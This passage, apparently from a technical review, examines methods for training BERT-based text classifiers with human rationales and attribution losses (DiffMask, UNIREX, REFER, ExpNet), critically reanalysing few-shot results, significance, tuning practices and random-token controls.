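Freezing the extractor fixes its parameters, but its scores still depend on the task model's hidden states. The gradient of L_int therefore passes through the extractor to those hidden states and then to the task model's parameters. In PyTorch, setting `requires_grad` to `False` for only the extractor's parameters freezes the extractor without blocking this gradient. Detaching the hidden states or running the extractor inside `torch.no_grad()` would block it, and L_int would have no effect on the task model.

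The path creates a risk, because the task model can change its hidden states to reduce the extractor's loss without changing how it makes decisions. Suppose the film classifier has weights (0, 2), so it relies entirely on the genre. Each word's hidden state contains two numbers. The classifier adds up the first numbers to get its logit and doesn't use the second. The extractor uses both, and its score is σ(first + second − 1).

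| "Superb western" | Hidden state of "superb" | Hidden state of "western" | Scores | L_int | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.40 | 2 |
| After | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0.73, 0.73 | 0 | 2 |

The attribution loss has fallen to zero, but the classifier still uses only the genre and still gets "superb musical" wrong. In practice, the gradient would change both numbers, so some of the change might be real. But the task loss doesn't prevent a change in the second number, and BERT's hidden states have 768 numbers where such changes could occur.

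Refitting the extractor offers some protection, which one-pass training lacks. If the extractor now kept "superb" and masked "western", the prediction would change by 0.33, which is more than an m of 0.1 allows. The extractor would have to select "western" again, and L_int would rise. Logging L_int just before and just after each refit is therefore useful. If it jumps back up every time, the task model is probably adapting to the extractor without learning to use the rationale.

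The figures that Chen and colleagues report for 1-shot intents give some reason for concern:

| Training | Requests where the rationale scores higher | Accuracy on those requests | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 58.57% | 72.44% | 52.44% |
| Extractor loss, multi-round | 81.28% | 75.75% | 16.52% |

The scores changed a great deal. But multiplying each accuracy by its share of the requests gives a total of 64.2% before and 64.7% after, so many of the correct predictions seem to have moved from one group to the other. This calculation is inconclusive because the totals don't match the reported accuracies of 65.7% and 70.2%, perhaps because the table averages four runs or omits requests without keywords. Chen and colleagues also measured the scores only with the guided method. Erasing words from the same models' inputs would test more directly whether the rationale had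 become more important.

### Training the extractor and task model together

Other methods train both networks at once and use the human marks to train the extractor. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) trains the extractor to predict the gold rationale while training the task model to depend on the words the extractor selects. In DiffMask, by contrast, the extractor has to follow the task model.

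If ℓ is the task loss on a given text and r is the set of words selected by the extractor, the task model has two additional losses:

L_comp = max(−m, ℓ(full text) − ℓ(text without r)) + m

L_suff = max(−m, ℓ(r alone) − ℓ(full text)) + m

These are training versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the margin m stops them from falling without limit. Chan and colleagues usually weighted them equally, so the full-text term cancels and the sum depends only on ℓ(r alone) − ℓ(text without r), as long as neither loss has reached its limit. The task model learns to classify correctly from the selected words and to do badly without them. As with the erasure loss, some of the effect may come from training on altered texts.

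The extractor selects the top k% of tokens, and this selection has no useful gradient. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses therefore train the task model but can't directly improve the extractor's choices. One version of UNIREX uses separate language models for the extractor and the task model. Another gives them a shared encoder, which turns the text into hidden states and is affected by all the losses. Sharing an encoder lets human marks influence the task model but, as with the frozen extractor, the hidden states can encode which words people marked without the classifier using that information.

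Chan and colleagues report that their best version beat the strongest baselines by an average of 32.9% across five datasets, on a composite score that weights faithfulness, plausibility and task performance equally. Each measure is rescaled so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, so the composite indicates little about accuracy. On the commonsense questions of CoS-E, a method that classifies from the extracted words alone set the bottom of the scale with an accuracy of only 20.4%, so accuracies of 62.1% and 64.6% became scores of 0.94 and 1.

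Human rationales had no visible effect on accuracy in a separate test on SST, in which Chan and colleagues replaced the extractor with fixed marks. Accuracy was 93.8% with gold rationales, 94.1% with random ones, and 93.5% when every word except the gold rationale was marked. These differences are within the variation between runs. Gold rationales did produce better faithfulness scores than random ones, so the choice of marks affected how the model behaved when words were missing.

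*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) makes the top-k% selection trainable, so that the task model's losses can also train the extractor. It makes a selection, shifts the scores in the direction that should lower the loss, selects again, and uses the difference between the two selections as the gradient. If "the" drops out and "playlist" comes in, the update lowers the score of "the" and raises that of "playlist". Random noise in the scores lets the method try different selections.

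The table compares the two methods with ordinary training, where the scores came from integrated gradients. Agreement is the F1 between the selected words and the words people marked.

| Training | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E agreement | e-SNLI F1 | e-SNLI agreement | e-SNLI sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.6 | 0.48 | 90.8 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| UNIREX, separate models | 62.5 | 0.70 | 90.5 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
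| UNIREX, shared encoder | 62.1 | 0.69 | 90.6 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| REFER | 64.2 | 0.69 | 91.1 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Both methods greatly improved agreement with human rationales, as expected, since the extractor trains on them. REFER also made the selected words almost sufficient for the model's prediction. Task performance changed by less than two points in every case, and UNIREX lowered it slightly. These experiments used the full training sets, so they don't rule out larger gains with fewer labels.

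Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also compared REFER with and without the explanation losses. With them, agreement on e-SNLI rose from 0.25 to 0.79, while accuracy fell from 90.5% to 90.3%. Accuracy fell by up to about a point on four of five other test sets. It rose from 76% to 78% on the fifth, but that set has only 50 examples, so the gain comes from one sentence pair.

REFER's highlights were also often plausible when its predictions were wrong. Agreement with the human marks was 0.70 for incorrect predictions and 0.80 for correct ones. The highlighted words were less sufficient for the incorrect predictions, scoring 0.157 compared with 0.049 (lower is better). An extractor that has learned what people usually mark can therefore produce a convincing explanation for a decision that the model made in some other way.

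Training both networks from scratch is even harder if the task model sees only the selected words. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) call this a "chicken and egg" problem, because neither network can learn until the other is good. UNIREX and REFER reduce this problem by also training the task model on the full text.

### Learning to explain a model without changing it

Human rationales can also train an extractor without changing the model it explains, so the model's predictions stay the same. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) does this for BERT with a network called ExpNet, which has only 417 parameters. For each token, ExpNet takes as input 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, two from each of the 12 heads: the weight from the marker at the start of the text to the token, and the weight from the token to the marker. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into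 a score for the token.

Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third, using only examples that BERT had classified correctly. The training marks for sentiment and grammar came from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while people marked the test examples. The table shows agreement with those people as an F1 score:

| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | Grammar (CoLA) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
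|---|---|---|---|
| Random marks | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet came first on all three tasks, but its grammar result is weaker than it looks. Random marks beat all 12 existing methods on that task, and ExpNet's 95% confidence interval (0.389 to 0.547) only just excludes the random score. The existing methods had to select the 15 highest-scoring tokens in each sentence, while ExpNet could choose how many to mark. Many CoLA sentences have fewer than 15 tokens, so the existing methods probably marked nearly everything. On a measure that depends only on how tokens are ranked, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech.

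Mihaila considers agreement with people a better test of explanations than deleting words, because deletion creates unnatural text. But agreement can't show whether BERT used the words that ExpNet selects. De Cao and colleagues wanted to detect a model's flaws, which usually appear where it does not behave as people do, so they did not use human annotations to judge DiffMask's faithfulness.

An extractor like ExpNet is therefore a poor choice for an attribution loss. It has already learned to give high scores to the words that people mark, so L_int could be low from the start even if the task model relied on a shortcut. DiffMask's scores can differ from the human rationale when the model relies on other words, and the attribution loss can correct the model only when there is such a difference.

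## Training with 1 to 500 labelled examples

Chen and colleagues tested gradient, erasure and extractor losses on the same data in 2023, and theirs still seems to be the only such comparison. All their models start from BERT-base. For SNIPS intents, a softmax layer turns BERT's output into one of seven labels. For SNIPS slots, a conditional random field picks the most probable sequence of labels from a set of 72. For natural language inference, BERT reads a premise and a hypothesis from e-SNLI together and chooses one of three labels.

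The 1-, 3-, 10- and 30-shot intent sets hold about 7, 21, 70 and 210 requests. An n-shot slot set needs more requests because every slot label has to appear n times, although one request can cover several labels. The inference sets have 100 or 500 sentence pairs. Each few-shot score is the average of four runs with different random seeds.

The table gives each method's best score across its versions, as percentage accuracy for intents and inference and as F1 for slots.

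| Training data | Labels only | Gradient | Erasure | Extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents, 1-shot | 65.71 | 67.71 | 75.79 | 70.21 |
| Intents, 3-shot | 79.18 | 83.04 | 86.29 | 85.86 |
| Intents, 10-shot | 91.00 | 92.11 | 92.43 | 91.92 |
| Intents, 30-shot | 93.79 | 94.57 | 94.61 | 94.00 |
| Intents, all 13,084 | 97.64 | 98.39 | 98.25 | 97.96 |
| Slots, 1-shot | 38.14 | 39.02 | 39.53 | 41.32 |
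| Slots, 3-shot | 50.97 | 51.73 | 52.83 | 53.10 |
| Slots, 10-shot | 67.05 | 67.76 | 69.27 | 69.26 |
| Slots, 30-shot | 81.70 | 82.16 | 82.66 | 82.00 |
| Slots, all 13,084 | 95.22 | 95.99 | 95.83 | 95.54 |
| Inference, 100 pairs | 54.03 | 68.44 | 68.89 | 65.44 |
| Inference, 500 pairs | 62.84 | 69.77 | 71.82 | 67.60 |

The largest gain on intent classification falls from 10.1 points at 1-shot to 7.1 at 3-shot, 1.4 at 10-shot and 0.75 with the full training set, where it amounts to about five of the 700 test requests. Erasure performs best on few-shot intent classification, and the extractor performs best on 1- and 3-shot slot filling. Gradient losses perform best only with the full SNIPS data, though they nearly match erasure on natural language inference with 100 pairs.

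The table slightly favours erasure because it had eight versions in the comparison, while gradients had five and the extractor had two, and the best result tends to be higher when there are more versions to pick from. A practitioner has to choose one version before seeing test results. The highest average for a single version across all twelve settings is 76.68 for erasure, 76.18 for the extractor and 75.10 for gradients, compared with 73.11 for training on labels only.

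These averages depend heavily on inference. For the loss that pushes the gradients of marked words to be positive, the two inference settings account for about 85% of the average gain. On 30-shot slots, all four losses that Huang and colleagues designed did 0.6 to 1.5 points worse than training on labels alone.

### Which gains are larger than chance?

With seven training requests, results vary a lot from run to run. The next table covers one version per task: erasure with uniformly random replacements for intents, the multi-round extractor for slots, and erasure with BERT's replacements for inference. Both erasure versions first train on labels alone. Brackets show the standard deviations that Chen and colleagues report. The last column divides each gain by a rough standard error, √((s₁² + s₂²)/4), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and 4 is the number of runs.

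| Training data | Labels only | With attribution loss | Gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents, 1-shot | 65.71 (7.30) | 75.79 (4.94) | 10.08 | 2.3 |
| Intents, 3-shot | 79.18 (6.17) | 86.29 (1.51) | 7.11 | 2.2 |
| Intents, 10-shot | 91.00 (1.40) | 91.67 (1.21) | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| Intents, 30-shot | 93.79 (0.62) | 94.32 (0.80) | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Slots, 1-shot | 38.14 (1.92) | 41.32 (1.17) | 3.18 | 2.8 |
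| Slots, 3-shot | 50.97 (1.23) | 53.10 (0.81) | 2.13 | 2.9 |
| Slots, 10-shot | 67.05 (0.58) | 69.26 (0.53) | 2.21 | 5.6 |
| Slots, 30-shot | 81.70 (0.12) | 82.00 (1.54) | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| Inference, 100 pairs | 54.03 (13.66) | 68.89 (0.88) | 14.86 | 2.2 |
| Inference, 500 pairs | 62.84 (7.38) | 69.18 (1.51) | 6.34 | 1.7 |

With four runs on each side of a comparison, a gain must be roughly 2.5 to 3.2 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. Only the extractor's gains on 1-, 3- and 10-shot slots meet this threshold. The two most striking results, on 1-shot intents and on inference with 100 pairs, fall short of it.

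This test may be too strict because it treats the runs as independent. On 1-shot intents, training with the positive-gradient loss gives exactly the same average (65.71) and standard deviation (7.30) as training on labels alone. Apparently the loss had no effect there, and each seed gave the same result with and without it. If each seed also fixes which seven requests the model sees, comparing the methods seed by seed would remove much of the noise. That comparison requires the score of every run, so these scores are worth publishing whenever the training set is this small.

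### Failed runs on inference

A standard deviation of 13.66 on inference is unusually large, and one failed run could explain it. Suppose three of the four labels-only runs reached 60.9% and the fourth got 33.5%, roughly chance for three labels. Their average would be 54.0 and their standard deviation 13.7, which match the reported figures. Other combinations fit too, but if this one is right, about 8 points of erasure's gain were an improvement over the runs that worked, and the other 7 came from avoiding the failure.

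A practitioner can also avoid failed runs without rationales, by discarding any run whose accuracy on held-out data is near chance and training again with another seed.

Two other details support this. All 15 versions beat training on labels alone by at least 8 points on 100 pairs, although their losses have little in common. One of them, erasure with uniform replacements and warm-up, gained 13.6 points with α set to 0.001. If L_int were 3, it would add only 0.003 to a task loss that starts at about 1.1. The term could matter more once the model has memorised its 100 pairs and the task loss is close to zero, but it seems unlikely to teach the model much about inference.

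Drawing random replacement words can also change the random numbers that the program uses afterwards, such as those for shuffling the data. A seed that led to a failed run without the attribution loss might then lead to a good one with it, regardless of which words the rationales mark. Setting α to 0 while leaving the rest of the code running, including the draws, would test for this. Running the labels-only model with more seeds would also help, and it takes less compute than anything else in the experiment.

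### Training on labels first

Chen and colleagues recommend warming up by training on L_task alone before adding the attribution loss, L_int. This is separate from their learning-rate warm-up. On 1-shot intents, L_int started lower after the L_task warm-up and reached zero sooner. This shows that L_int became easier to minimise, which does not necessarily make the classifier more accurate.

Each of the four replacement strategies was run with and without warm-up in all twelve settings. Scores were higher with warm-up in 30 of the 48 comparisons and lower in 18. The table shows the change in a few of the settings.

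| Training data | Mask | BERT | Word frequency | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents, 1-shot | +0.97 | +0.32 | +0.11 | +2.47 |
| Intents, 3-shot | −0.21 | −1.22 | −0.82 | +0.25 |
| Slots, 10-shot | −1.34 | −0.41 | −0.05 | −0.81 |
| Slots, 30-shot | +0.58 | +0.73 | +0.69 | +0.48 |
| Inference, 100 pairs | +5.43 | +6.81 | +1.69 | +3.24 |

Warm-up helped all four strategies on inference with 100 pairs, which accounts for about 70% of its average benefit, but hurt all four on 10-shot slots. In the other settings, the changes are mostly smaller than the variation between runs.

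Even the clear cases are hard to interpret because other settings changed at the same time. The best 1-shot intent result used one epoch of warm-up, which meant a single update before the attribution loss began. The version without warm-up also had half the learning rate, an α of 0.6 instead of 4, and an ε of 1 instead of 0.5. Any of these changes could explain the 2.47-point difference better than one warm-up update does.

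Warm-up is still a sensible default for the erasure loss because it is simple to implement and was more than a point worse in only two of the 48 comparisons. A gradient loss on the correct class's log-probability fades as the model becomes confident, so a short warm-up is safer than training to convergence.

### Loss weights and margins

No single α or ε worked everywhere. These are the settings that Chen and colleagues selected for erasure with uniform replacements and warm-up:

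| Training data | Learning rate | α | ε | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents, 1-shot | 0.0004 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 epoch |
| Intents, 3-shot | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 epochs |
| Intents, 10-shot | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.01 | until fully trained |
| Intents, 30-shot | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 2 epochs |
| Slots, 1-shot | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.05 | 5 epochs |
| Slots, 3-shot | 0.0001 | 1 | 4 | 1 epoch |
| Slots, 10-shot | 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 1 epoch |
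| Slots, 30-shot | 0.00008 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 epoch |
| Inference, 100 pairs | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10% of batches |
| Inference, 500 pairs | 0.00008 | 1 | 1 | 1 epoch |

The selected α varies by a factor of 10,000 and ε by a factor of 400, with no steady trend as the amount of data grows. The method may be so sensitive that each dataset needs its own values, or so insensitive that the search chose by chance among settings that score about the same. The published results include only the selected settings, so they can't show which explanation is right. A plot of the development score against α would show this, and would need no runs beyond the search itself.

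The extractor's settings varied less. On intents and slots with up to 10 shots, α stayed between 0.1 and 2 and was usually between 0.5 and 1, so 0.5 is a reasonable starting value with the ratio loss.

### Seven training examples and 700 for tuning

Chen and colleagues tuned these settings on the SNIPS development set, which has 700 labelled requests, and used early stopping. For few-shot intents, most versions trained for at most 70 epochs with an early-stopping setting of 7, presumably the number of epochs without improvement before training stopped. At 1-shot, the program could therefore check the model against 700 labelled requests after every update on seven training requests.

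A team with 700 labelled requests would not train on only seven. Moving 210 of them into the training set would give roughly the 30-shot condition, where training on labels alone reaches 93.79%, 18 points above the best 1-shot result. The few-shot scores show what the methods can do when someone already knows the right settings, not what a team with only seven labels would get.

The labels-only model could use the development set too, but it has no α, ε or warm-up length to tune. Searching more settings can find better ones, but it also makes it more likely that some score well by chance. In 1-shot intents, an average over four erasure runs has a standard error of about 2.5 points. With ten equally good settings and independent results, the best would beat the typical one by about 3.8 points by chance. Sharing seeds would reduce this gap, since every setting would be trained on the same samples,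 whether easy or difficult. Some of the luck would carry over to the test set, because the same trained models produce both scores.

Differences in early stopping can also confound a comparison. On inference with 500 pairs, the early-stopping setting was 30 for the erasure versions with warm-up and 5 for those without it. Word-frequency replacement scored 1.5 points higher with warm-up, but longer training may be the reason.

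There are several ways to choose settings when labels really are scarce:

- Tune on a different dataset with plenty of labels, then carry the settings over unchanged.
- Choose α so that the two loss terms have similar sizes, as Ross and colleagues did.
- With 100 or more examples, use cross-validation inside the training set and give the labels-only model the same number of trials.
- Fix the number of updates in advance instead of stopping early.

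The first option is the cleanest test of a method because it uses no extra labels from the new task. It might also produce much smaller gains, since the selected values differ so much between SNIPS and e-SNLI.

### Would the keyword list work by itself?

The intent keywords come from the full training set, so a model in the 1-shot setting has seven labelled requests plus keywords that summarise thousands. Chen and colleagues did not test how well the keywords predict intent without BERT, for example by counting each intent's keywords in a request and choosing the intent with the most.

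They analyse four requests in detail, and this program would classify all of them correctly:

| Request | Matching keywords | BERT trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|
| add karusellen to jazz brasileiro | add | PlayMusic (wrong) |
| what are the movie schedules | movie | SearchCreativeWork (wrong) |
| rate the current chronic five stars | rate, stars | SearchCreativeWork (wrong) |
| play the newest music by evil jared hasselhoff | play, music | PlayMusic (right) |

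Four examples are too few to establish the program's accuracy, and the program can't separate the two intents that share the keyword "book" when a request contains no other keyword. But it needs no training and would take a few minutes to write. If it scored above 75.79% on the test set, the erasure loss would be an inefficient way to use the list at 1-shot.

Labelling more requests is another alternative. Going from 1-shot to 3-shot adds about 14 labelled requests and raises the labels-only model's score by 13.5 points, more than the best attribution loss gains at 1-shot. By linear interpolation, the keyword list improved the score about as much as ten extra labels would. An annotator could probably sort ten short requests into seven intents in less than the 15 minutes that the list took. The keywords also help at 3-shot, but the labels-only model exceeds the best 3-shot score when trained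 on 70 requests.

The results for natural language inference look more favourable. Training with an attribution loss on 100 pairs gave 68.89% accuracy, compared with 62.84% for training on labels alone with 500 pairs. The rationales seem to replace more than 400 labels in this case, although the labels-only runs were unstable, which exaggerates the advantage.

### Did better attribution scores cause the gain?

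Chen and colleagues argue that paying more attention to rationales improves performance. Their evidence is a breakdown of 1-shot intent accuracy by whether the rationale scored higher than the other words. Let s be the share of requests where it did, A₁ the accuracy on those requests and A₀ the accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

A = s·A₁ + (1 − s)·A₀

A change in A is the sum of three parts. The change in s contributes one, with the old accuracies held fixed, and the changes in A₁ and A₀ contribute the other two, weighted by the new shares. For the erasure loss, s rose from 81.57% to 85.33%. The old accuracies were 68.86% and 37.86%, a difference of 31.0 points, so the change in s contributed 0.0376 × 31.0, or 1.2 points. The table gives all three parts for both methods.

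| Source of the change, in points | Erasure | Extractor |
|---|---|---|
| More requests where the rationale scores higher | +1.2 | +4.5 |
| Accuracy on those requests | +7.8 | +2.7 |
| Accuracy on the rest | −0.2 | −6.7 |
| Sum of the parts | +8.8 | +0.5 |
| Reported gain | +10.1 | +4.5 |

Most of the erasure gain comes from higher accuracy on requests where the rationale scored higher. Since 82% of requests were already in this group, the attribution loss can have moved only a few into it. The model mostly improved on requests where it already ranked the words as intended.

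For the extractor, the larger share of such requests would alone produce the whole reported gain, but lower accuracy on the other requests cancels nearly all of it. The loss may have raised the rationale's score mainly on requests that the model already classified correctly. The remaining requests would then be mostly ones it misclassified, and the model would be no more accurate overall.

The parts don't add up to the reported gains. This is more likely because the published figures are averages over four runs than because requests without keywords were left out. An average of products can differ from a product of averages, and the discrepancy here has the sign expected if runs with a higher s were also more accurate. For the omitted requests to explain it, they would have to make up at least 14% of the test set for erasure and 16% for the extractor, and the trained models would have to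 get every one of them right.

Such a pattern wouldn't show that the scores cause the accuracy either. Learning to connect "playlist" with AddToPlaylist makes a model classify more requests correctly and also depend more on that word. Any training that improves the classifier could therefore raise s, including training on randomly chosen tokens.

### Four earlier studies

Experiments on longer texts give stronger support to the idea that rationales can stand in for labels. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) used 200 labelled hotel reviews with highlighted rationales for each of three tasks: judging the reviewer's opinion of the location, cleanliness and service. A review often covers all three, so a label such as "negative" for location doesn't show which sentences it refers to.

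They doubted that human marks are a good target for attention as they stand. In "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom", the annotator marked the whole phrase, but a good classifier concentrates on "cleanest", "clean", "rooms" and "bathroom". Their method learns to convert one into the other:

1. Train a classifier with attention on tens of thousands of labelled beer reviews, and record its attention weights.
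2. Use an existing method to generate rationales for the beer reviews automatically.
3. Train a second network to predict the attention weights from the rationales and the text. An extra loss makes the representations of beer and hotel reviews hard to tell apart, so that the network also works on hotels.
4. Feed the 200 hotel reviews and their human rationales into this network to get attention targets.
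5. Train the hotel classifier on the labels and these targets.

In practice, the parts are trained jointly, except the automatic rationales and the final classifier. The table shows percentage accuracy. All four classifiers start from an encoder trained on beer reviews and unlabelled hotel reviews.

| Attention target | Location | Cleanliness | Service | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.42 | 86.95 | 87.37 | 84.91 |
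| Human rationales | 82.10 | 87.15 | 86.40 | 85.22 |
| Converted rationales | 84.52 | 90.66 | 89.93 | 88.37 |
| Attention from a model with many hotel labels | 85.43 | 92.09 | 92.42 | 89.98 |

Using the marks directly added only 0.3 points on average and lowered accuracy on service. Converting them first added 3.5. The ideal attention in the last row is a reference that can't be used in practice, because it needs the labels that the method is supposed to save. The converted targets were much closer to it than the human marks were. On location, for example, the average cosine distance was 0.24 for the converted targets and 0.52 for the marks.

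A classifier without rationales needed 800 labelled reviews to match the converted targets on location, 3,100 on cleanliness and 1,900 on service. Bao and colleagues cite an estimate by Zaidan and colleagues that adding rationales roughly doubles the cost of annotation. By that estimate, 200 reviews with rationales cost about as much as 400 labels, so the saving is between twofold and nearly eightfold. It depends on having a large labelled dataset from a related task, which the SNIPS experiments did not use. Bao and colleagues tuned their models under conditions closer to a real shortage of labels, with only 200 development reviews for each hotel task.

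With very few labelled examples, a large model may be the wrong starting point. *Combining Unsupervised Pre-training and Annotator Rationales to Improve Low-shot Text Classification* (Melamud, Bornea and Barker, 2019) combined rationales with BERT and with a pre-trained bag-of-words method, which represents a text by its words' vectors and ignores their order. On two English datasets, the bag-of-words method clearly did best with a few dozen training examples or fewer, while BERT and a convolutional network needed more data to do well. The 1-shot and 3-shot intent sets, with about 7 and 21 requests, are both in that range, so a comparison on BERT alone can't show that any attribution loss is the best use of rationales there.

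Jayaram and Allaway (2021), in *Human Rationales as Attribution Priors for Explainable Stance Detection*, trained a classifier to detect a writer's stance on a topic, using rationales from crowd workers for a small fraction of the training data. When data was scarce, the rationales improved the classifier's reasoning, especially on difficult inputs such as sarcastic ones. Kamp and colleagues describe the method as training attention-based scores to look more like human explanations. Better reasoning by that measure mainly means more plausible explanations, and it doesn't imply that the classifier needs fewer labels.

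How a model learns from the marks also matters. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions and is given the teacher's explanations only during training. An explanation is good if it helps the student predict the teacher's output on new texts. One kind of student trains its attention to match the explanation, while a multitask student learns to predict the explanation as a second output. Both worked, but the attention-trained students did better, particularly with little data. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the second output may learn too little from the rationales, or that the main classifier may not make full use of what the shared parameters have learned.

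### Evidence since 2025

Kamp and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no systematic comparison of ways to learn from rationales across a wider range of tasks. They trained only attention and token classifiers in their experiments on six datasets, so their results don't rank gradient, erasure and extractor methods.

The closest recent few-shot study is *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training*. It varies the source of the target scores, but every model learns from them through integrated gradients. Readers can compare the same target at two data sizes, but not different interpretation methods. On Banking77, a set of customer questions with 77 intents, five examples per intent make 385 questions.

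| Banking77 | Labels only | Combined targets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, ordinary test questions | 74.04 | 78.63 | 4.6 |
| Full training set, ordinary test questions | 92.63 | 93.51 | 0.9 |
| 5-shot, misleading keywords | 53.82 | 58.05 | 4.2 |
| Full training set, misleading keywords | 70.29 | 84.97 | 14.7 |

As labels accumulate, the gain shrinks on ordinary questions, as it did on SNIPS, but more than triples on questions with misleading keywords. More labels from the same source don't necessarily teach a model to ignore a misleading word, so an attribution loss may still help after its few-shot advantage has gone. However, the way the researchers chose the keywords may favour the combined targets.

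## Checking that the rationales themselves produce the gain

An attribution loss can raise accuracy even if the marked words are useless, because it changes every gradient update and may slow overfitting. Some versions also train the model on extra inputs. Beating a model trained on labels alone therefore doesn't show that the rationales helped. Anyone who reports a gain should also train a model with randomly chosen tokens in place of the rationales, and inspect the trained model with an attribution method that the loss didn't use.

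### Replacing the rationales with random tokens

Herrewijnen and colleagues ran the random-token control on attention in a March 2026 paper. For each training text, they randomly picked as many tokens from outside the human rationale as there were in it. If the rationale covered most of the text, they used all the tokens outside it.

The experiments used BERT and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same kind, on four datasets: IMDb film reviews, shorter review snippets from SST, HateXplain posts, and VAST newspaper comments for or against a topic. The training sets had 100, 200 or 500 texts, or the full set (519 for VAST and 14,102 for HateXplain). Every model trained for five epochs, and each result is an average of three runs.

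Five losses compared the marks with the last layer's attention: squared error, absolute error, Kullback–Leibler divergence, the order loss, and "attention mass", which sums the attention on unmarked tokens. A second baseline used an entropy loss intended to spread attention evenly over the text.

The table shows BERT's F1 after training on IMDb, with the results for human and random tokens averaged over the five losses. A model that gives every review the same label would score about 0.33.

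| Test data | Training reviews | Labels only | Entropy loss | Random tokens | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 100 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| IMDb | 200 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| IMDb | 500 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| IMDb | 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Four other test sets | 100 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Four other test sets | 200 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
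| Four other test sets | 500 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Four other test sets | 1,472 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With 500 reviews, human rationales raised F1 on IMDb by 0.15 and random tokens raised it by 0.13, so only 0.02 of the gain can be due to which words people chose. On the other test sets, random tokens did slightly better than human rationales. With the full training set, neither made much difference.

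Individual results varied far more than these averages. With squared error and 100 reviews, human rationales scored 0.71 and random tokens 0.41. With absolute error and 500 reviews, random tokens led by 0.92 to 0.81. Three runs are too few to measure a small advantage. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, it takes about 50 runs with each type of rationale for a 2-point difference to reach two standard errors. Human rationales may therefore have a small real advantage, and on IMDb their average was higher at every training size.

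On IMDb, 100 labelled reviews were enough for DeBERTa to reach an F1 of 0.91, which left little room for improvement. On SST with 200 texts, training on labels alone gave an F1 of 0.58. Four of the five losses raised this to between 0.88 and 0.91 with human rationales and to between 0.89 and 0.92 with random tokens. The order loss failed with both, giving an F1 of 0.33.

Hate speech was an exception. These are DeBERTa's F1 scores on *HateXplain* with 500 training posts, where labels alone gave 0.39:

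| Loss | Random tokens | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Absolute error | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Squared error | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Order loss | 0.44 | 0.43 |

For the first three losses, the random-token scores had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.19, so some of those runs probably learned the task while others failed. With human rationales, the same losses worked every time. This advantage disappeared with all 14,102 posts, where human rationales and random tokens both gave scores between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with 0.68 for labels alone.

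Apparent copying errors make some of the other comparisons unusable. The published results for BERT on *HateXplain* are identical to those on SST. Many of DeBERTa's results on new data are identical for human and random tokens, including the standard deviations.

### Why might random tokens help?

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the attention loss adds noise, which keeps the model from overfitting. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that a model could lower its training loss only by memorising the examples. Trained on the labels alone, BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With an attention loss, neither did, and the curves looked much the same whether the loss used human or random tokens.

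With the smallest training sets, the main problem may be too little training rather than overfitting. Five epochs on 100 reviews in batches of 16 amount to only 35 updates, and an F1 of 0.57 suggests that BERT had learned little. For SST with 100 texts, the hyperparameter search chose a learning rate of 0.0000001 for the labels-only model, which is too low to change it noticeably in 35 updates. Some of the gains may therefore come from a poorly trained baseline, which more updates and a sensible learning rate would fix.

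The human and random targets were also similar. An IMDb review has 489 tokens on average, of which 33 are marked. After the softmax that Herrewijnen and colleagues apply, the marked tokens together have only 16% of the attention target, so moving the marks to 33 other tokens shifts just 10% of it. A sharper target might have separated the two conditions more clearly. But the attention-mass and order losses, which use the marks directly, showed a similarly small difference. With 500 reviews, they averaged 0.90 for human rationales and 0.87 for random tokens.

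The entropy loss had almost no effect, but this may not show that an attention loss has to favour particular tokens to help. Herrewijnen and colleagues multiplied each loss by a factor meant to bring it to the size of the task loss, and the factors they print for the entropy loss are all either negative or zero to two decimal places. If the program used these values, it reversed the loss in some experiments and nearly removed it in others.

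Meaningless text can also help when a language model learns to write explanations. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to rate how natural a conversation sounds. In some versions, the model learned to output a text along with the rating. The errors below are averages over seven test sets.

| Text added to the rating | Mean squared error |
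|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from real explanations | 0.0154 |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 |

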